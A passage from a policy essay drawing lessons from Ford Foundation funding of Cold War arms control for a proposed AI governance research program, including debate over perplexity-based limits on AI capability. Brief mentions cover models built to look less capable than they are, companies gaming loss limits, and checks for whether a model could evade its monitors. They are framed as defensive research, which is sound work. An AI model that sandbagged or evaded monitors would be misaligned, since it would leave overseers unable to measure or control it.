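Arms control theory came a little later. The strategist Colin Gray, whom Adler cites, dates its invention to between 1958 and 1960. Ford had started paying for the London institute and Harvard's center by then, so it was at least involved in the field. But its grant covered only about 15 percent of the Harvard center's first-year budget, and Schelling wrote his 1958 paper for RAND. The timing makes Ford's influence less likely for the argument against missile defenses. The physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented that argument to a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, early in 1964, several months before Doty's group first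 met the Soviets with Ford's money.

Peace research is the field Ford has the strongest claim to have started. The scholars behind it met at Ford's Stanford center in 1954–55, and their journal followed in 1957. They might have found one another anyway, since Herbert Kelman already had a newsletter, but the new group formed after Ford had provided money.

Dates can rule Ford out as the source of an idea, but they cannot show why the idea spread. Ten people may have similar ideas in the same year, and which of them still has a job in the subject five years later may depend on a grant. The late grants are the most informative about this effect. Arms control had few courses and few students before 1973, and soon after Ford paid for a training program it had more of both, as well as a journal. Student interest may already have been growing after the arms agreements of 1972, but the program gave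 interested students a way to pursue the subject.

### What refused applications could show

The best evidence would come from scholars Ford turned down. Suppose Ford funded ten scholars who wanted to write books about arms control and refused ten others who were about equally good. If nine of the funded scholars finished their books and eight of the others did so with other money, Ford's support added about one book for every ten scholars it funded. If only two of the others finished, Ford's choices largely determined what the field would contain.

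The comparison works only if the two groups were similar. Foundations try to choose the stronger applicants, who would have done better even without a grant. A historian would need to compare applications that were narrowly approved or rejected, and see the reasons officers gave at the time.

Hardly any refusals are known in these subjects. Shepard Stone refused Healey a small grant, but a much larger one followed. No clear refusal of peace research has come to light, so the claim that Ford held the subject back depends on how little it gave. Officers' letters in the Rockefeller Archive Center might reveal more refusals. But a scholar who heard in 1960 that Ford liked area studies may have written a proposal about Indonesia instead, and the file would show only a successful application.

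### What other countries can show

Comparing countries with different patrons gives a rough test of how much funding mattered. Publicly funded peace research institutes survived in Norway and Sweden, while Michigan's center closed. This suggests that funding made a difference, but questioning deterrence was also easier in countries without nuclear weapons. The two explanations are hard to separate because no country in this period was an obvious example of one with both nuclear weapons and generous public support for peace research.

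The Soviet Union had the weapons but no private foundations. According to RAND analysts whom Adler cites, Soviet military planners showed no interest in the technical approach to arms control in the early 1960s, and another scholar noticed some change only after the Cuban missile crisis. If owning missiles led automatically to the idea of stability, Soviet strategists should have reached it at about the same time as the Americans. They apparently did not, which gives some support to Adler and Wilson, who both think that particular people had to develop and promote the idea. The comparison is weak evidence about the influence of foundations, because so much else about Soviet intellectual life was different.

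Comparisons within the United States hold more things constant. Harvard and Cornell both received Ford grants for arms control in 1973, but Cornell produced more critics and fewer officials than Harvard, so Ford's money did not determine what sort of center it paid for. MIT's center had CIA contracts, while Harvard's said it had never taken CIA money, but both had Ford's support and came to spend much of their effort on economic development. Ford's preferences could explain this, but so could economists' widespread interest in the dozens of colonies then becoming independent.

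The MIT center could provide a better test of patrons' influence, because it gave up CIA contracts in 1966 while its scholars stayed largely the same. A list of its projects and their patrons for the five years before and after would show whether its research questions changed when the CIA money stopped. If they did not, either the scholars had been following their own interests or Ford and the remaining government agencies wanted the same things as the CIA.

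## What a comparable program for AI governance would fund

AI governance means the rules, institutions and agreements that guide how companies and governments develop and use artificial intelligence. Ford's cases suggest several things a patron of AI governance research could usefully fund. But simply copying the grants of 1958 or 1973 would cause problems, because different people now hold the secrets, much of the money comes from AI, and the technology changes faster.

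Scholars of nuclear weapons could learn some government secrets by consulting for the Pentagon, but the most important facts about advanced AI are inside companies. In the fall of 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the leading developers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something. METR could therefore be more open than most Cold War consultants, but readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust.

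The Ford Foundation's wealth came from cars, so a treaty limiting missiles would have had little effect on it. Some of the largest new fortunes that could fund AI governance consist of shares in AI companies, and a strict limit on AI could reduce their value.

RAND's study of bomber bases took about three years from the first request to the full report, and its advice remained useful for only a few years after that. AI companies often replace their best models within months. If a scholar spends three years studying one model, the result may have historical value but won't be much help to an official deciding what to do about the model's successor.

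### Who pays now

In October 2025, Ford and nine other American foundations announced Humanity AI, a coalition that planned to spend $500 million over five years. The table compares this announcement with those of three other important funders.

| Funder | What it announced | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks (October 2025) | Shares in OpenAI |
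| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years (October 2025) | Ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur |
| Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy | About $40 million for one round of technical safety research (early 2025) | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | £100 million to start its predecessor (2023) | The British government |

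These figures are only a guide to scale. They come from announcements made between 2023 and 2025, and none covers governance research alone, so they do not show what the funders spend on it today. The Coefficient Giving figure, for example, is for one round of technical work, and the funder also makes grants for policy research.

Like Ford's early grant lists, the announcements use broad categories that make it hard to tell how much money would go to a particular field. At Harvard in 1965, research on war probably received less than a tenth of a grant for "international studies". Humanity AI named five areas of work: democracy, education, culture, labor and security. If it divided its money equally, security would get $20 million a year to cover everything from fraud to weapons. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion is for health as well as AI, and it came with no deadline. One percent of it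 would provide $250 million for governance research, more than four times what Ford committed to the university arms control centers in the 1970s, after adjusting for inflation. But researchers who accepted the money would be studying how to restrain the company whose shares had funded their work.

Government institutes are less exposed to this conflict but have a different one, because their governments want AI to be safe and also want their own countries to lead in it.

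### Seven things to fund

The portfolio below is inferred from Ford's cases, and its costs cover five years in 2026 dollars. American consumer prices are now very roughly 11.5 times their 1958 level, 10.5 times their 1965 level, 7.5 times their 1973 level, 5.5 times their 1977 level and 5 times their 1978 level.

| What to fund | Nearest case | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standing seminar | Harvard–MIT seminar | Harvard center's running costs: $20,000 a year × 11.5 × 5 years | $1.2 million |
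| An institute outside the leading country | London | $150,000 × 11.5 for three years, then two-thirds of $550,000 × 10.5 | $5.6 million |
| US–Chinese technical talks | Talks with Soviet scientists | Ford's grant unknown; guess of $1 million a year | $5 million |
| Research on verification | Cornell | Three teams × $80,000 a year × 7.5 × 5 years | $9 million |
| Training for successors | Harvard, 1973 | $3 million × 7.5 | $22.5 million |
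| Work that rejects the prevailing framework | Michigan | 15 percent of the money for the first six lines | $7.6 million |
| Endowments | Harvard and Cornell, 1977–78 | $4 million × 5.5, plus $500,000 × 5 | $24.5 million |

The program would cost about $75 million in total, or 15 percent of Humanity AI's announced budget. That is similar to Ford's commitments to the university centers between 1973 and 1978, which come to about $58 million in the same dollars.

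The cost would probably be higher. Harvard's program had 21 fellows and four directors in its second year, and if Ford was paying $600,000 a year, that was $24,000 a person, or $180,000 today. This is enough for a postdoctoral researcher and a share of an office, but it would not attract many people away from AI companies, and it leaves nothing for the computing time that some of the research would need. If everything cost twice as much, the program would need $150 million.

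**The seminar** would cost the least and could start first. Like the Harvard–MIT group, it would meet off the record. It would have to include people who work at the AI companies, since they know things nobody else does, but they should come as individuals and should not be a majority. Competing firms would also need a lawyer's advice before their staff discussed limits on their products, a difficulty Schelling's group did not face. To improve on the original at almost no cost, members would disclose their consulting work and shareholdings to one another, and the group would deposit its minutes in an archive that opened after ten years, so that historians could see which arguments had failed and who had made them.

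**The institute** would give people outside the United States a place to work out their own views. London's experience suggests that the first grant should cover a director and an office, with more to follow if the institute proves useful. The institute could publish an annual count of AI computing capacity and of the measurements companies have released, much as the London institute counted Soviet and NATO forces. It should cite a source for every figure, which the first London count did not do. It should also have at least one large supporter besides the founding patron from the beginning.

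The cost estimate for **the US–Chinese talks** is based on guesses. It assumes two meetings a year for about 30 people, at $250,000 each, and $500,000 for a small staff. Chinese and Western scientists have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety since 2023, so the talks could build on those meetings, as Paul Doty's committee could build on Pugwash. Doty's group met the Soviets only twice in its first four years, and no one has shown that the missile defense treaty depended on it. A patron should therefore fund ten years of talks or be prepared for no results. The participants should also include a few people their governments find inconvenient, which Doty's group did not.

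**Verification** means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Satellites could count missile silos, but they cannot see what a computer is training. Outsiders have estimated this from the number of chips a company owns, and have sometimes been badly wrong. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. A government limit set at that number would have allowed most of those models. Three university teams could work on different parts of the problem, such as how an inspector could confirm that a company ran an agreed test on the model it actually uses, without learning how the company built it.

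**Training** has the best support in Ford's record, because the 1973 grants had visible results within a few years. A similar program for AI would train computer scientists alongside lawyers and political scientists for two years. It should choose at least some of its host universities by open competition, because McGeorge Bundy's method of approaching old colleagues was quick but left out anyone he did not know.

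The **reserved share** is an inference from something Ford did badly. Michigan's peace researchers got at most about $500,000 a year from Ford in today's dollars, and they had to compete for it with professors who controlled the committees. The $7.6 million would come to about three times as much a year, and it should go directly to the researchers. It might support scholars who want to stop the development of more powerful AI, others who think that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms, and others who expect AI to be an ordinary technology. These scholars disagree with one another as well as with the AI companies, and the money should not go only to the group the patron likes best.

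The last budget line, **endowments**, protects the others from changes in funders' priorities. The MacArthur Foundation gave far more to arms control than Ford did and later left the nuclear field. According to Krepon's *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, MacArthur first made a large bet on ending the production of material for nuclear weapons, and when production continued, its new leaders moved to other problems. Krepon objects that the aim should be to manage such a danger year after year, since nobody will eliminate it soon. He has an interest in saying so because MacArthur had supported his work, but he's right that a foundation can easily mistake an unsolved problem for a failed grant.

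At a 5 percent payout, $24.5 million would produce $1.2 million a year. That is about an eighth of what the other lines cost, but it would cover four-fifths of the share reserved for critics. This would be the best use of the money because critics have the fewest other funders.

Someone needs to enforce the terms, or a university may ignore them, as Cornell did. A new patron could pay the capital in five yearly installments and withhold the next one if the university missed its own contribution. After the last installment, the agreement could require the fund to go to another named university if the first defaulted. The patron should also publish the agreement, so that the people it was meant to help know what the university owes them.

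### Measuring a limit on AI capability

In November 2026 the companies themselves began to argue about how anyone would measure AI's level if developers agreed not to build beyond a certain point until they could control it. This program could help answer that question.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) explains that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the stage in which it is trained to predict a very large body of text. The model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of one, and learns to predict the next. If a model always gives the correct next token a 50 percent chance, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely answers. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which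 would be 0.69 in this example. A lower loss means better prediction.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's scores fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to under 0.8 for its newest models. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects another set of transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor what AI does. He has not said where the first limit should be or when it should start. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have since called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step.

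How quickly the scores are falling matters a great deal. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of OpenAI's 13 published scores, finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. OpenAI would take four and a half years to get from 0.80 to 0.70 at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. But the new rate is based on only a few models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Thezvi doubts this but notes that the test text was small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

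Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their models hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word article equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. One model divides the article into 1,250 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.80. The other divides it into 1,600, so its loss per token is 0.625. If the rule barred any loss per token below 0.70, only the second company would be in violation. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic look much closer to any limit. People at OpenAI quickly replied that this was easy to adjust for and that they had not proposed a specific rule. Measuring loss per character would fix the example, but each company would still be testing its models on its own text, which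 in OpenAI's case comes from its own computer code.

Anthropic replied on December 4. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) warned that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of what finished models can do. The first three columns of the table show the figures that Faisal reports from Kaplan's essay, and the last two apply a pair of invented limits.

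| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score | Would a loss limit of 0.89 stop it? | Would a score limit of 145 stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | No | No |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | No | No |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 | Yes | No |

The loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three Anthropic models had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A company could therefore get around a loss limit by doing more reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reinforcement learning has safety problems of its own.

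A score limit has a different weakness, which is that a company learns the score only after it has built the model. Loss gives an earlier warning, because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Tests also become less useful over time, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Using both loss and test scores is probably the sensible course, and the two companies are closer to agreeing on this than their exchange suggests. Pachocki asked for "other measurements" from the start. Kaplan, according to Faisal, wants a capability score, checks on whether a model could evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how far AI is accelerating AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies.

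Scholars paid by neither company could do work that the companies cannot credibly do themselves. They could write a new test text, in several languages and on many subjects, and keep it secret so that no model sees it in training. An outside body would then run both companies' models on the text and report the loss per character, which would put the two curves on the same scale for the first time.

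They could also check how well a model's loss predicts its abilities. Before a company tested a new model, they would record which abilities they expected from its loss, and afterward they would count how often they had been right. A lower loss does not guarantee greater ability. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), a technical paper, shows that perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, does not always favor the more accurate model. A new model that is more confident than an old one gets a better score only if it is also correspondingly more accurate.

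In an invented example, a cautious model predicts the right word in eight cases out of ten. It gives the correct word a 70 percent chance in those eight and a 30 percent chance in the other two, so its loss is 0.53. A more confident model is right in nine cases, giving the correct word a 99 percent chance each time, but in the tenth it gives the correct word only a 0.1 percent chance. Its loss is higher, at 0.70, even though it makes fewer mistakes.

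A third project would test how easily companies could cheat. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a company could easily raise a model's perplexity while hardly reducing the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures would be easier to game, though he agrees that deliberate sabotage would work. University researchers could settle this on small models, with one team training them to look worse than they are and another trying to detect the deception. If the best methods could make a model's loss look 0.03 higher than it really is, a limit meant to apply at 0.70 would have to start at 0.73.

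Finally, scholars could ask what companies would be tempted to do under a limit, as Schelling did with limits on missiles. Stein-Perlman warns that companies waiting at the limit would keep discovering better training methods, so if the agreement broke down or a rival stole the methods, someone could go far past the limit very quickly. He would rather limit the computing power companies use, or make them wait before using new models. Davidmanheim would stop all training until there are agreed rules. Company research departments are unlikely to spend much time studying that last option, so outside scholars have good reason to.

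One of the three verification teams in the portfolio could do much of this for about $600,000 a year, plus computing time, though it would still need the companies' cooperation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Scholars should accept such offers only if they are free to disclose when a company has withheld something important, as METR was.

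### Is AI too different from nuclear weapons?

The comparison with nuclear weapons could mislead a funder. Two governments controlled almost all the warheads, and warheads are hard to make and fairly easy to count. Many companies build AI and sell it to the public, and a thief can copy a model. Strategic stability depends on whether weapons would survive an attack, which has no close equivalent in AI.

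This objection is a good reason not to borrow the doctrines of arms control, but the portfolio mostly borrows ways of organizing research, which worked for people with very different ideas. Oslo's peace researchers benefited from a secure institute as much as London's strategists did. The objection also affects which researchers to fund. Matias cites a reviewer's argument that nuclear scientists became so influential because governments rarely used the weapons and had to rely on experts' speculation. Many people use AI every day, so there is much more to observe. A seminar only of people who forecast catastrophes would miss what teachers, patients and office workers already know about these systems. Part of the training money should therefore go to people who study AI in use.

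### Are universities too slow?

Some groups were extremely slow, as Berkeley was with its first Ford grant. But the Harvard–MIT circle did its best-known work in about a year because its members already knew the subject and one another.

A later case shows how useful it can be to have such people ready. After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed spending American defense money to help the Soviets secure and dismantle their nuclear weapons, but they had to withdraw the plan. Meanwhile, with money from the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation, Ashton Carter and colleagues at the Harvard center that Ford had endowed were writing a report on what might happen to the weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. Carter briefed Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, and then a larger group of senators, several of whom changed their minds.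 Congress passed a similar plan within weeks of the first one's withdrawal. Soskis (2013) reports in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a study of philanthropy's part in the law, that the program had eliminated more than 7,500 warheads by 2009.

Soskis does not credit the report alone for the law. Nunn was already worried about the weapons, Soviet visitors had warned him about them, and Lugar brought Republican support. Congress might have passed a similar law without the report, but Soskis thinks it would almost certainly have taken longer, when speed mattered. Ford had started paying for the center 18 years earlier, and that long-term funding made a quick answer possible.

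There may not be 18 years to prepare for AI. If the most dangerous developments come within a year or two, most of the money for training will come too late. A patron who takes that possibility seriously should pay for the seminar, the talks and the work on measurement first, since existing experts can begin those in a few months. But dropping the training entirely would be a mistake, because people in 1960 also had reason to think the crisis would come soon, and in 1973 Bundy found that hardly anyone had trained successors.

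### Would the field adopt its patrons' assumptions?

A comparable program would probably influence the researchers it funded to some extent, if only because, as Schelling remarked, researchers hope for another grant. Benjamin Wilson studied Cold War experts who advised the government while representing weapons developers. In the Harvard Gazette interview, he said he suspected that some of the most influential experts of this kind now come from Silicon Valley. He added that many of the Cold War arrangements had been hidden, so it might take a future historian to understand the present ones. Matias sees a parallel in technologists who say that only more research on dangerous systems can protect society. He also thinks that companies may try to define words such as "safety" to suit themselves. He proposes stable jobs for independent evaluators in universities, government, nonprofits and auditing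 firms, and admits that this is a financial argument too.

Fellows such as Randall Forsberg, at the center Ford funded at Harvard in 1973, show that a patron's friends sometimes choose people who disagree with them. But Ford did not require this, and another director might have chosen differently. The reserved share would make such choices less dependent on one director's tolerance.

A patron whose wealth comes from AI should go further and give the money irrevocably to a separate body, with trustees the patron does not appoint and no prospect of a second gift. The researchers would then have no reason to please the patron. This is an inference from Schelling's remark, and no Ford grant tested it fully, since even the endowed centers kept looking for other money. The patron would also lose the power to correct mistakes. An outsider assessing the body's independence could check whether it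 had ever paid someone to make the best case for stopping the patron's own company.
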